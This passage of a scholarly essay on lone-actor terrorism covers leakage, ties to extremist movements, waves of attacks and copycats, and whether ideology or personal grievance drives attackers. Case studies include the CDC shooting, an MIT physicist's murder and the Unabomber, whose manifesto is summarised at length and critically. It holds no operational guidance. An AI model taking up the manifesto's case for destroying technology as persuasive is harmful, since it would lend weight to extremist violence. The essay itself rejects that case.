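Leakage can also come too late to be useful. Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, studied the man who murdered eleven people in Pittsburgh in 2018. He posted 627 times on one social network that year, and many of the posts were antisemitic, but the only one that Amman and colleagues classify as leakage appeared about a minute before he started shooting. Leakage rates don't reflect timing, so he would count the same as someone who confided in his brother six months before an attack.

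### Affiliation as a matter of degree

CNA scored offenders' ties to other extremists, following the proposal by Borum and colleagues to treat loneness as a matter of degree. The researchers picked 20 of the database's variables and gave points for each. Recruitment by an extremist group earned three points, for instance, and a radicalised friend or relative earned two. Encountering an ideology through social networks also earned two, but encountering it through books or manifestos earned none.

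The scores ran from zero to 25, but very few offenders scored zero and few came near the maximum. If lone and group terrorists were two separate kinds of people, the scores should have clustered at both ends. When CNA divided the offenders into four equal groups, the average scores were 2.8, 4.9, 8.6 and 17. So most offenders had some connection to other extremists, though often a slight one.

The method may exaggerate this result. Where information was missing, the researchers filled in the most common answer among comparable offenders, which makes poorly documented people look more alike than they were. The score also measures ties to extremists, not loneliness. The man who shot at Republican politicians during a baseball practice in 2017 scored only four, but he was married and had run a contracting business.

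The least affiliated quarter of offenders killed an average of 1.7 people each, against 0.35 for the most affiliated quarter. In 2022, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security also judged lone actors to be the most lethal domestic extremist threat (CNA 2025). But the database includes the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, which killed 60 people. If the gunman is among the 80 least affiliated offenders, he alone accounts for 0.75 of the 1.7. When the researchers looked only at attacks with casualties, they found no significant difference in the number of deaths. Schuurman and his colleagues found the reverse, with 0.62 deaths per attack by lone actors and 1.60 per attack by groups.

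Offenders who attacked industrial facilities had an average affiliation score of 15.6, the highest for any type of target. Environmental extremists who attacked universities, often their laboratories, averaged 13.5. Many of these people belonged to the Earth Liberation Front or the Animal Liberation Front and carried out attacks together. The typical attacker of a technical site in the United States between 2001 and 2020 was therefore not a lone actor. Environmental and animal-rights extremists were also among the least likely to leak. Of the 36 with usable data, 8 did so by the narrow definition. But members of a clandestine group can talk to each other, so this low rate may not hold for someone who has the same cause but no group.

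### Why lone attacks come in clusters

Lone-actor attacks cluster in time and place. In a dataset of about 330 attacks in Europe and North America, the number rose markedly after 2009 and peaked several times. One of the peaks came in 2019 and 2020, after a gunman murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. ISIS-linked attacks in Europe increased from 2014, peaked in 2017 and then declined, and attacks by groups followed a similar pattern.

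The theory of scattered attacks attributes these clusters to the attackers' ties to wider movements. Its name comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who used "scattered attacks" for dispersed, loosely coordinated violence that accompanies a larger conflict. Its proponents studied how 30 lone actors had radicalised. About half had been members of a radical circle, and some had left or lost it before they attacked. A Danish man of Somali origin, for example, had fought for the militia al-Shabaab and been arrested in Kenya. He came home, broke off his old contacts in frustration, and only then decided to attack alone. The other half had stayed on the margins. Some were too passive to join, some were so difficult that other activists avoided them, and some drifted in and out. Even people with such weak or strained ties to a movement can get from it an enemy, a justification and news of what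 others have done.

The theory then describes three ways in which attacks by separate people can form a wave.

In a *parallel response*, people with no connection to each other react to the same event. When large numbers of refugees arrived in Germany in 2015, several right-wing extremists may have decided independently to attack. But people react to an event only after it has acquired a meaning. The Danish newspaper cartoons of Muhammad led to lone attacks only after activists had spent a long time turning them into a symbol of injustice.

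*Diffusion* is the spread of ideas and methods from one person or movement to another. A method can spread even between people who hate each other's cause. Vehicle attacks, for example, became common in Israel and the Palestinian territories, then jihadists in Europe adopted them, and later right-wing extremists did too.

In *interactive coordination*, attackers who have never met present their actions as parts of one campaign, cite earlier attackers and call on others to follow. Each attack shows sympathisers that others like it are possible. Several far-right attackers, including those in Christchurch and in Halle, Germany, referred to Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. Later attackers in the series also referred to each other.

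The evidence for clustering is stronger than the evidence for any one of these mechanisms. Any of the three could produce a temporary rise in attacks, and proponents of clustering expect real waves to combine them. Some clustering would also occur by chance, especially within a single country that has only a few attacks a year. Explicit references to earlier attackers are the best evidence of a connection, since unconnected people reacting to the same news would have no reason to cite each other.

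In the dataset, lone attacks are common among jihadists, right-wing extremists and single-issue militants such as opponents of abortion, but rare among left-wing militants and separatists. The researchers take this as a sign that some movements are more likely than others to produce lone actors. If they are right, the number of lone attacks on technology will depend partly on which movement takes up opposition to it. Anarchists, who have carried out much of the sabotage so far, tend to work in cells.

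### Does reading the same material make someone part of something?

Lubrano makes a similar argument about recent attacks on people connected with AI. In Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026), he objects to calling the attackers lone wolves because they are "embedded in some sort of digital ecosystem". The article also reports that the attacks had no demonstrable ties to one another and that none of the attackers claimed to belong to a shared organisation.

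Lubrano is right that someone who spends his evenings in online forums is not completely isolated. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, similarly described the 52 offenders in the FBI study as "rarely completely isolated and alone" (Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'*). Half of them had a relative or associate who sympathised with an extremist ideology, according to HSToday.

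Reading propaganda is a much weaker tie than this. In *Bombing Alone*, 68 per cent of the lone actors had read or watched a wider movement's propaganda, but only 48 per cent had met its activists in person and 35 per cent had interacted with them online. About a third had recently joined a group or movement, which, as Welner points out, means that two thirds had not. Almost a fifth of the ordinary people Clemmow and colleagues surveyed had also looked at extremist propaganda. If looking at it made someone part of an extremist milieu, the milieu would include millions of people who will never hurt anyone.

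A person can feel part of a community without having met any of its members. A seminar abstract from the University of St Andrews describes an "imagined extremist community" that influences lone actors, particularly right-wing ones. A man who believes that thousands of others share his cause may draw courage from that belief, but if none of them has heard of him, none of them can encourage, restrain or report him.

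To judge how alone an actor was, it helps to ask whether other people responded. When someone posts about violence and others applaud, they are all taking part in an exchange. The response can also be a refusal, as when moderators at the campaign group Stop AI told the man now accused of attacking Altman's home that discussing violence would get him banned. In the FBI study, a group or organisation had marginalised or rejected 40 per cent of the offenders at some point. Contact with a movement is therefore poor evidence that the movement approved. Neither applause nor rejection changes who counts as a lone actor, because that depends on whether someone directed the attack, and responses in a digital ecosystem are not orders.

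### Copycat effects

Amman and colleagues distinguish two ways one attack may lead to another. *Contagion* is a rise in attacks, usually lasting about two weeks, after a heavily publicized mass attack. A *copycat effect* lasts months or years, and the later attacker imitates the earlier attacker as a person as well as his actions.

Plenty of evidence shows that attackers admire their predecessors. The man who attacked a synagogue in Poway, California, in 2019 mentioned the Pittsburgh killer five times in his manifesto. The gunman who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022 wrote the Pittsburgh killer's name on his weapon, and a man who attacked a bar in Bratislava that October had listed him as a role model two days before. At the request of Amman and colleagues, the monitoring organisation CEMAS searched channels and groups belonging to Terrorgram, an online network that promotes violence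 to hasten the collapse of society. Only 536 of the nearly two million messages named him, and most of those were forwarded copies, but mentions rose every October, the month of his attack, and his admirers were still commemorating him six years later.

It is much harder to establish whether the later attacks would have happened without the earlier one. Many of these attackers named several predecessors, so no single predecessor can be held responsible. A person may also decide on violence first and look for heroes afterwards. CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11* describes an attacker who fired into a Minneapolis church in August 2025 with weapons that bore political memes, the names of earlier killers and the words "there is no message". The names are evidence that the attacker admired those killers, but they do not explain why the attacker wanted to kill.

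Researchers can more easily show that an earlier attack influenced how someone attacked than that it influenced their decision to attack, because they can trace a slogan, a type of target or a manifesto format from one case to the next. To show that publicity causes additional attacks, they would have to find that more attacks follow heavily reported ones than follow similar ones the press largely ignored. They would also have to rule out that the earlier and later attacks were reactions to the same political event.

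## Are lone actors driven by ideology or by personal grievance?

Many lone actors have both an ideology and a personal grievance, and researchers disagree about which does more to produce the violence. Neither is enough by itself, since many people hold extreme views or feel badly wronged and never attack anyone. An ideology isn't necessary either, because some lone attackers have no recognisable cause. But when an attacker has a cause, it seems to strongly influence whom he attacks.

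### Three explanations

Some researchers think people attack mainly because of what they believe. The main recent evidence is *Sacred violence* (Holbrook, 2025), which analysed 6,000 pieces of content that 100 UK terrorists had consumed between 2004 and 2021. *New research reveals ideology is “essential” to understanding terrorism* (Dynon, 2025) reports that these terrorists were deeply immersed in extremist ideology, debated it, and often produced their own material to justify their actions. People who spend that much time on a set of ideas probably take it seriously. But Holbrook's subjects were all terrorists, so the study cannot show how many equally devoted readers never became violent. Some of the terrorists may also have decided on violence first and then looked for a justification.

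*The psychology of lone-wolf terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2011) suggests on theoretical grounds that ideology, ideas of justice and empathy may matter more for a lone attacker than for a member of a group. A political cause benefits all its supporters, including those who sacrificed nothing for it, so each of them has a reason to leave the risks to others, which economists call the free-rider problem. Armed groups overcome this problem with rewards, punishments and loyalty among comrades, but a lone attacker has none of these.

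On the opposing view, personal grievance comes first and ideology justifies it. A man whose career or marriage has failed takes up a cause because it makes his resentment seem nobler. Alberda, Duits and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying risk factors for Jihadist terrorist offenders committing homicide*, compared 21 jihadists convicted of homicide with 30 convicted of other terrorist offences. All of them were jihadists, so jihadist ideology alone cannot explain why only some of them killed. The killers were more likely to have a grievance, according to a 2023 editorial, *Grievance-fueled violence*. The samples are small, though, and a jihadist's grievance may be political rather than personal.

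Other researchers think ideology and grievance combine. *The Enigma of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Spaaij, 2010) found that lone attackers tend to build their own ideologies out of personal frustrations and broader political, social or religious aims. If so, asking which is the real motive makes little sense, because the attacker sees his own misfortune as one instance of a larger injustice.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the ideology caused the attack or only justified it, in which case the attacker would have found another justification and attacked anyway. Nobody can observe what he would have done without the ideology, but a history of switching between ideologies would suggest that ideology was not what drove him.

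### Radical opinion and radical action

*Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2014) uses two pyramids to separate what people think from what they do. In the opinion pyramid for jihadism, the base is Muslims who reject the whole jihadist account of the world. The next level is those who think the West is at war with Islam, followed by those who think violence in Islam's defence is justified and, at the top, those who feel a personal duty to take part. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing political, through legal activists and people who break the law for a cause, to terrorists who kill civilians. A person can be high in one pyramid and low in the other, and can reach the top of the action pyramid without passing through the levels below.

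Most people with radical opinions do nothing violent. In a telephone poll of 500 British Muslims in July 2005, 5 per cent said further suicide attacks in the UK would be justified. That would be about 50,000 of Britain's roughly one million adult Muslims, but police had made only several hundred terrorism-related arrests since 2001. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that about one in a hundred of those who justified such attacks had moved to violent action.

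The estimate is rough because terrorism arrests include people who did nothing violent, and because telling a pollster that an attack is justified is very different from feeling obliged to carry one out. McCauley and Moskalenko found no poll that asked about a personal duty to fight. People who feel such a duty may be much more likely to act on their opinions.

People can also take radical action without radical opinions. McCauley and Moskalenko had earlier identified twelve ways people radicalise, and at least three require no radical ideas: revenge for a personal injury, love for somebody already in a group, and the search for excitement, status or money. Love for a member draws people into groups, so it does little to explain lone actors, but the other two could apply to them.

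McCauley and Moskalenko also suggest two types of lone attacker. *Disconnected-disordered* attackers have a grievance and weapons experience, keep to themselves and often show signs of psychological disorder. This type draws partly on research about assassins and school attackers, most of whom act alone. *Caring-compelled* attackers feel other people's suffering unusually strongly and believe they are personally responsible for reducing or avenging it.

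Vera Zasulich, a Russian activist, is an example of a caring-compelled attacker. In 1877 a governor, Trepov, had a student prisoner flogged for failing to take off his hat. Zasulich had never met the student, and as a noblewoman she was in no danger of a flogging herself. She asked whether any revolutionary group planned to respond, and when none did, she shot Trepov. She made no attempt to flee, and a jury acquitted her. She and a friend had drawn lots to decide which of two officials each would attack, so she was not entirely alone, but nobody directed them.

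If these types are real, grievance may drive some attackers and ideology others. But McCauley and Moskalenko base the types on a few case histories and on research about other kinds of offenders. The types would also help little in identifying attackers in advance, because both descriptions fit many peaceful people.

### Grievance-fuelled violence and fixation

Other researchers start with the grievance and treat ideology as one detail among many. They study *grievance-fuelled violence*, which groups lone-actor terrorism with school and workplace killings, assassinations and other attacks by people who feel wronged. *The role of grievance in fatal family violence* (Cooper, Pathé and McEwan, 2022) traces the idea to studies of people who threatened, stalked or attacked public figures, often in pursuit of a highly personal cause.

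In *Understanding the role of grievance and fixation in lone actor violence*, Brooks and Barry-Walsh (2022) argue that sorting attacks into terrorism and non-terrorism distracts from similarities between the attackers. They compare two knife attacks in New Zealand supermarkets. In May 2021 a man wounded four people in Dunedin, and that September another man wounded seven in Auckland. Officials called the Auckland attack terrorism within hours because the attacker supported ISIS, but considered the Dunedin attack random. Yet both men were in serious distress. The Dunedin attacker had lost his mother and was homeless, and the Auckland attacker was lonely, depressed and angry at a world he thought unjust.

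The two attackers also differed in important ways. The Auckland attacker had expressed support for ISIS for years, so police were following him around the clock, although they could not prevent the attack. The Dunedin attacker became agitated when a shop declined his bank card, and he attacked within the hour. Explaining both attacks only by the attackers' distress would leave out why police were already following the Auckland attacker.

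Fixation is an obsessive preoccupation with a person or cause that crowds out the rest of someone's life. It can grow out of a private quarrel or a public issue, so its presence doesn't show whether grievance or ideology drives an attacker. Brooks and Barry-Walsh cite a study that found evidence of pathological fixation in 81 per cent of 377 perpetrators of mass violence and lone-actor attacks. That figure is high, but it comes without a base rate for fixation among people who don't attack. Fixation is still more useful to an assessor than age or employment, because relatives and colleagues can notice it getting worse.

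The category of grievance-fuelled violence has no clear boundary. Cooper and colleagues reviewed 102 published homicide cases. Of these, 38 involved the killing of a family member, and they judged 20 of those to be grievance-fuelled. If the category includes both terrorists and men who kill their wives for leaving them, it is far wider than its usual examples suggest.

The case for grievance is also partly circular. For ten school killings in the review, Cooper and colleagues assumed a grievance because similar killers had had one, so a finding that these killers have grievances in common partly reflects that assumption. Brooks and Barry-Walsh themselves call grievance-fuelled violence "a blurry construct".

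### How lone actors compare with other killers

If ideology made lone-actor terrorists a separate kind of offender, they should differ clearly from people who kill for other reasons. Clemmow, Gill and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence*, using data on 68 lone-actor terrorists and 115 solo mass murderers from the United States. They combined the two samples and used software to group similar offenders, with separate groupings for background, recent stress, preparation, leakage and ties to others. They checked which groups contained the terrorists and which contained the mass murderers only after the groups were formed. The table shows some of the groups.

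| Group | Lone-actor terrorists | Mass murderers |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable background, with much mental illness and chronic stress | 19.1% | 44.4% |
| Criminal background | 32.4% | 36.5% |
| Recent stress in close relationships | 5.9% | 25.2% |
| Recent stress from injustice, prejudice or disrespect | 35.3% | 37.4% |
| High leakage | 82.4% | 58.3% |
| No known ties to other extremists or offenders | 16.2% | 60.0% |
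| Many such ties | 42.6% | 7.0% |

Every group included both kinds of offender, and the two hardly differed on some subjects. They differed most in their ties to other people. Clemmow and colleagues think these ties may explain why the terrorists prepared more, since contacts can make an attacker more capable, or at least more confident. They conclude that ideology "per se, does not matter".

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Clemmow and colleagues suggest that a shared ideology gives people the opportunity to form such ties, which would make ideology an indirect cause. Some differences may also come from how they chose the cases. The mass murderers had all killed at least four people, while the terrorists included people who had only planned an attack. Plotters who talk about their plans are easier to catch, so including them would raise the leakage rate among the terrorists.

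The study also included a group called "fixated", which contained 25.2 per cent of the mass murderers but only 2.9 per cent of the terrorists. Everyone in this group was obsessed with some event or phenomenon and had a history with the place they attacked. Nearly two thirds of another group, in which terrorists were over-represented, were also obsessed, so the low figure doesn't mean that terrorists are rarely fixated. But fewer people in that second group had a history with the place they attacked. The mass murderers were therefore more likely than the terrorists to combine an obsession with an attack on somewhere they knew.

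*Cut From the Same Cloth* (Liem, van Buuren and Schönberger, 2018) compared 98 European lone actors with 300 ordinary homicide offenders. The result for mental illness depended on how missing data were handled. The lone actors were younger, more often single and better educated, but the two groups differed more in their attacks. Lone actors were more likely to use guns and to attack strangers in public, while the other offenders tended to attack people they knew, in private. Liem and colleagues suggest that lone actors use violence as a means to a further aim, whereas much ordinary homicide expresses an emotion such as rage.

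Part of this contrast comes from how the lone actors were selected. According to Sarma and colleagues, Liem's team included a lone actor only if the attack had a target beyond its immediate victims. That rule excludes most men who kill a wife or a drinking companion, which helps explain why the remaining attackers chose strangers.

Both studies compare offenders with other offenders, so neither can show whether ideology makes violence more likely. Researchers would have to follow people with similar grievances, some who had adopted an ideology and some who had not, and compare how many in each group became violent. Attacks are so rare that such a study would need an enormous number of people.

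### Does the broad category hide what ideology does?

Critics can object that grouping all these attackers together obscures the influence of ideology, especially on their choice of target. *Key Issues and Research Agendas in Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Spaaij and Hamm, 2015) discusses research by the political scientist Michael Becker, who describes lone attackers as weak opportunists. In his account, ideology is the main influence on whom they attack, but their limited means often lead them to strike in areas they know. A research institute that wants to know whether it is at risk needs to know whom potential attackers blame, not just that they have a grievance.

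Supporters of the category reply that they do not want to ignore ideology. Brooks and Barry-Walsh call for analyzing each case separately, including the attacker's ideology, mental health and circumstances. Clemmow and colleagues add that a person's surroundings affect which ideas he comes across. Personal history can also determine the target, as when someone attacks a former employer. The objection is therefore strongest for attackers with an established cause, though it is weaker as an explanation of why they became violent.

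### Mixed motives in the Aarhus University shooting

On 5 April 1994 a student shot four women at Aarhus University in Denmark, killing two of them, and then killed himself. Danes remember it as the country's only school shooting. Ebbrecht and Lindekilde were the first researchers to read the complete police files, which run to more than 2,000 pages, and they found that he had two grievances (*From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence*, 2023).

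One of the man's grievances was academic. He had written almost a thousand pages of a thesis that was still far from finished, and he had changed supervisors twice. The authorities had withdrawn his benefits, and he owed 200,000 kroner. The other grievance was romantic. He'd had a girlfriend years earlier, but women had rejected him since, and about a year and a half before the attack he wrote in his diary that he hoped to kill women to punish them for his "scars". He had no known personal ties to any of his victims. Ebbrecht and Lindekilde argue that it takes both grievances to explain why he targeted women at the university.

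The evidence for the academic grievance is less direct. Police found no sign that he hated the university in general, and Ebbrecht and Lindekilde infer the grievance largely from his struggles there and his disputes with supervisors. He may also have had a third motive. His brother told police that he wanted to be Denmark's first mass murderer, and he collected newspaper reports about killers. Ebbrecht and Lindekilde could not determine how much each factor contributed.

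They think that today people might call the shooting an "incel" attack, after the online subculture of "involuntary celibates" who blame women for their lack of partners. That label did not exist in 1994, so journalists and the public used the one they knew. If an ideology is a shared set of ideas, the man's hatred of women was hardly an ideology then, though the same beliefs might count as one now. Whether an attacker seems ideological therefore depends partly on whether other people have already built a movement around his complaint. Someone who blames a new technology for ruining his life could likewise look like a troubled individual before such a movement exists and an extremist afterward.

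### Two attacks with scientific targets

On 8 August 2025 a 30-year-old man fired hundreds of shots at the Atlanta headquarters of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. He killed a police officer and then himself. The attack looks like a political protest, because the Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2025) found documents at his home expressing discontent with the COVID-19 vaccine. The bureau's director said he had written of wanting to make the public aware of his discontent (Kramon and Martin, 2025, *Shooter attacked CDC headquarters to protest COVID-19 vaccines, authorities say*).

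Other evidence points to a personal grievance. *CDC shooter believed COVID vaccine was harmful* (Haigh, 2025) reports that the suspected gunman blamed the vaccine for making him depressed and suicidal. His father told police that he had become fixated on the vaccine and was upset over the death of his dog. A neighbour said he believed that vaccines had hurt him and were hurting other people. ABC News' *Suspected gunman in CDC shooting had grievance toward Covid vaccine* (2025) also says his fixation grew as he struggled with his mental health, but notes that officials considered the information preliminary.

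Fusion fits this case best. He apparently saw his own illness as part of a wider harm, and his belief about the vaccine gave him a reason to attack the CDC in particular. It's much less clear that the belief made him violent, since he was also suicidal and might have harmed himself or others without it. Investigators have described what he wrote but have not publicly ranked these causes. A year later, Silva, Gregory and McCray (2026) cited the same document about the vaccine and reported no newer finding on motive in *HHS Secretary Kennedy attends CDC event for anniversary of Atlanta shooting*.

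The man who killed Nuno Loureiro, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a personal connection to him, although the killing looks at first like a clearer attack on science. Two days before the murder, on 13 December 2025, the 48-year-old carried out a mass shooting at Brown University. According to PBS News' *Shooter who killed MIT professor and Brown students planned attack for months*, he had dropped out of a doctoral programme at Brown in 2001 and had attended school with Loureiro in Portugal.

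In January 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts announced that the killer had recorded videos after the shootings but gave no motive in them for either attack. Fall River Reporter's *FBI, U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, release detailed findings* gives the conclusions the FBI published in April. The FBI found no link to terrorism. It believed he had accumulated grievances throughout his life, and that Brown and Loureiro represented his failures and the injustices he thought others had done to him. It thought violence probably helped him overcome shame and envy. The FBI also judged that he was mentally unwell and suicidal, but that this could not fully explain the attacks.

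The FBI is confident in this assessment, which draws on more than 260 interviews and the killer's writings and recordings, but it acknowledges that only he knew the real reason. His wish to overcome shame is therefore an inference, though his history with both targets is documented. Nothing in the published findings suggests that he objected to physics or to anything Loureiro's research might produce. Although Loureiro was a scientist, his murder was not an attack on technology, and including it in a list of anti-science violence would be misleading.

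### What turns on the answer for prevention

A prevention programme based on the assumption that ideology is always the main cause, or always just a cover for private wrongs, will miss people. The first assumption favours challenging extremist ideas, and the second favours help with debts, disputes and depression. Staff looking only for extremist beliefs would have had no reason to notice the man who killed Loureiro, and staff looking only at mental health might not have seen that the Atlanta gunman's complaint had a specific target.

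McCauley (2024) proposes dividing ideology into three parts. A *diagnostic frame* is a view of what is wrong and who is to blame, a *prognostic frame* is a view of what to do about it, and a *motivational frame* is a reason to take part. He cites research on the American anti-abortion movement, whose members shared a diagnosis but disagreed on whether to respond through politics, education, services for women or direct action. He recommends that prevention programmes challenge violent remedies but not the diagnosis, because peaceful activists share it.

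In *Can We Leave Ideology Behind* (2025), McCauley asks whether researchers could stop using the concept of ideology. Daniel Koehler, who studies deradicalisation, defends the concept in *A Response to “Can We Leave Ideology Behind?”*. He argues that his broader concept of ideology is meant for studying individuals, whereas the frames come from research on social movements. The two could still agree that a person's belief about who is to blame differs from his belief that violence is the remedy.

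That distinction matters when a cause has many peaceful supporters. According to START's *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko warn that programmes which fail to separate extreme ideas from extremist actions needlessly multiply the threat. Their latest account, *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026), recommends promoting non-violent activism and addressing grievances without reinforcing extremist narratives. In *The ABC Model* (2020), McCauley suggests that people may be easier to turn away from violence if nobody tries to change their opinions. This advice follows from the evidence that most people with radical opinions never act on them, but that evidence cannot show that programmes based on the advice work.

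Even a programme that identified the motive correctly would depend on somebody noticing the person. In Atlanta, somebody had contacted the police weeks before the attack because the gunman was talking about suicide. His father knew of his fixation, and a neighbour had heard his views on vaccines several times but said she had no idea he would attack the CDC. The man who killed Loureiro had planned the Brown shooting since 2022, moved from place to place and had no family or friends close enough to notice. The FBI concluded that bystanders had "little to no opportunity" to recognise what his behaviour meant.

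## What does the Unabomber case show?

Theodore Kaczynski's papers support two motives, a detailed theory of why people should destroy modern technology and a desire for revenge that he recorded in his diary. His anger helps explain why he became violent, and his theory the kinds of people he attacked. Investigators failed to find him for seventeen years, until two newspapers printed the theory and his family recognised it.

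### The bombings

Kaczynski was a Harvard-educated mathematician who had taught at Berkeley before moving to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted sixteen bombs. His first targets were universities and airlines, hence the "un" and "a" in "Unabomber". *The Non-Trial of the Century* (Mello, 2000) reprints the prosecutors' account of the victims. Mello, a law professor, was for a time Kaczynski's unpaid adviser, but had no doubt that Kaczynski was guilty.

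The Unabomber's bombs killed three people. Hugh Scrutton, 38, died in December 1985 from a bomb outside his computer rental shop in Sacramento. Thomas Mosser, 50, a public relations executive, died at home in New Jersey in December 1994 after opening a package. Gilbert Murray, 46, president of the California Forestry Association, died in April 1995 from a package sent to his office. The wounded included Charles Epstein, who researched prenatal disorders, the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter, and Percy Wood, the president of United Airlines. Another bomb started a fire in the hold of an airliner, and 18 people on board needed treatment for smoke inhalation. The usual total of 23 injured must leave some people out, because prosecutors name ten wounded people in addition to those 18.

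Kaczynski chose types of people more carefully than he chose individuals. The prosecutors name thirteen people killed or wounded. Five received a package at their home or office, two were assistants who opened a package meant for a professor, and six came across bombs in car parks or university rooms.

His theory explains most of the occupations on the list. His "industrial-technological system" included techniques of advertising and management as well as machines, so a public relations executive belonged to it as much as a computer scientist did. He also read radical environmentalist publications and apparently used one to pick some of his targets.

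### The argument of the manifesto

*Industrial Society and Its Future* is about 35,000 words long and argues for revolution from a claim about human nature. Kaczynski says people need goals that take effort and need to reach a reasonable number of them, which he calls the *power process*. He argues that in "primitive" societies, the struggle for food, water, clothing and shelter gave everyone such goals. People plausibly do need effort and success, but it is less clear that early societies provided enough success, since parents who lost several children were failing at the goal that mattered most to them.

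Kaczynski argues that industry has made survival easy, so people turn to *surrogate activities* such as hobbies, sport, research and activism. His test is to imagine someone who has to spend most of his energy meeting his physical needs, in varied and interesting ways. If that person wouldn't seriously miss an activity, it is a surrogate. Kaczynski thinks surrogates aren't enough to fulfil people, and that this is why so many feel their lives have no purpose. But nobody can run his test. If a biologist says her research fulfils her, Kaczynski can always reply that she would have been more fulfilled by working to meet her physical needs.

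Kaczynski adds that modern society causes *oversocialisation*. In his account, large organisations cannot work if people give in to anger or favour their relatives, so society trains them to suppress these impulses, and those who absorb the training most deeply feel constrained and powerless. He attributes depression, anxiety, eating disorders and drug abuse to living in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved. To show this, he would need evidence that such problems were rarer before industrialisation and that nothing else explains the difference, but he relies mostly on how well the explanation fits his theory.

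Kaczynski next argues that reform must fail because technology is a single system whose parts depend on each other, so nobody can keep the good parts and discard the bad. Modern medicine, for example, needs a chemical industry, computers and a rich economy to pay for them. He also argues that new technology tends to become compulsory. Cars at first gave their owners more freedom, but cities grew around them and many people could no longer get to work without one. In his view, each new technology looks worthwhile by itself, but together they leave people with less freedom.

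One objection to Kaczynski's case against reform is that governments have banned leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer without giving up industry. He conceded that a rational plan might someday solve environmental problems, but thought it would put people and nature under more control. His case therefore depends on defining freedom as living by natural human instincts, without control by large organisations. A reader who thinks of freedom as a choice of careers, or as not having to worry about famine, has much less reason to think reform is hopeless.

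Kaczynski concludes that if reform is impossible, only a revolution can help. He wants a small, deeply committed core to lead it, with the destruction of modern technology as its one overriding goal. He admits that the collapse would be painful, but argues that a later collapse of a larger system would be worse. He also considers what would happen if the United States gave up its technology while China and other dictatorships kept theirs. He answers that dictatorships are inefficient and would probably break down as well, an argument that looks much weaker now than it did in 1995.

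None of this justifies killing anyone. Kaczynski wrote in the manifesto that he had to kill people to get his message before the public, which at most explains how violence brought him readers. In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen looks for a stronger justification. On his reading, Kaczynski need not believe that the revolution will succeed, because he sees it as something like an escape from a concentration camp, worth attempting even if it will probably fail. That comparison works only if any bombed-out world, however much suffering it took to get there, is better than any possible technological civilisation. Moen thinks Kaczynski relies on this assumption, which almost everyone would reject, including most people who dislike modern life.

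### Was he an isolated madman?

Kaczynski lived and worked alone, but his ideas had ordinary sources. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Fleming (2024) traced them through the journals, drafts and unpublished essays that the FBI took from his cabin. Copies are now at the University of Michigan. Fleming also used Kaczynski's letters from prison and a second collection at Pennsylvania Western University. Earlier writers had mostly guessed at Kaczynski's influences from the wording of the manifesto.

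Much of Kaczynski's critique of technology comes from Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist who described technology as a force that escapes human control. His concepts of the power process and surrogate activities come from the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman, and oversocialisation apparently comes from the French biologist René Dubos. All four were well known, and some wrote for a wide public. The sociologist Musa al-Gharbi (2023) considers Kaczynski's writings less original than Kaczynski believed. An admirer of Ellul complains on The Society Pages, a sociology website, that Kaczynski badly misused Ellul's work.

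The papers also show that Kaczynski had begun developing his theory before the bombings and did not make it up afterward as an excuse. He complained about the scientific management of wilderness in a February 1969 letter, nine years before the first bomb, and a 1972 essay contains many of the manifesto's main ideas.

Kaczynski also looked for allies among environmentalists. In the 1970s he corresponded with Friends of the Earth, hoping to meet people who shared his hostility to technology, and he later wrote an essay urging the radical environmentalists of Earth First! to make technology their main target. But Fleming finds that almost none of his ideas came from environmentalists. He would have wanted to destroy the technological system even if it solved every environmental problem, while they would generally accept a technology that helped nature. He called himself an anarchist without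 having read the major anarchist writers, and later called that "a big, big mistake".

Whether Kaczynski counts as an environmentalist affects how dangerous environmentalists look. A study by Michael Loadenthal, which Fleming cites, covered 11,562 illegal incidents associated with the environmental and animal-rights movements between 1973 and 2010. Only four were fatal attacks, and Kaczynski carried out three of them. If he was not an environmentalist, only one of the fatal attacks remains. American conservatives presented him as one in the mid-1990s, and one television host compared the manifesto to a book by Vice President Al Gore. Fleming thinks this was partly retaliation, because the left had blamed Republicans and the gun lobby for the Oklahoma City bombing a few months earlier.

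Fleming's evidence shows that Kaczynski's beliefs drew on other people's thought, so they were not a purely private delusion. He could still have been mentally ill, since a person with a psychotic disorder can read Ellul and write a clear essay about him.

### The disputed diagnosis

In 1997 Kaczynski's lawyers told the prosecution that he had paranoid schizophrenia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kaczynski Has Schizophrenia, Defense Claims*. They wanted to argue that the illness had prevented him from forming the criminal intent the law requires. Kaczynski refused to let anyone present him as mentally ill and asked the judge to let him represent himself.

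The court then appointed Sally Johnson, a psychiatrist with the federal Bureau of Prisons, to assess whether he was competent to stand trial. Competence means being able to understand the proceedings and help with one's own defence, which many people with serious mental illnesses can do. Johnson found that Kaczynski was competent but also had paranoid schizophrenia, a diagnosis Fleming describes as provisional. She worked for the court, as the forensic psychologist Karen Franklin notes, so the defence lawyers' strategy cannot explain her conclusion. Fleming mistakenly describes her as a psychiatrist for the defence.

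The judge refused to let Kaczynski represent himself because the request came too late. In January 1998 Kaczynski pleaded guilty in return for a life sentence without parole. He later appealed, arguing that his lawyers' plans had coerced him into the plea, but lost. The case never went to trial, so no jury heard the experts question each other's conclusions.

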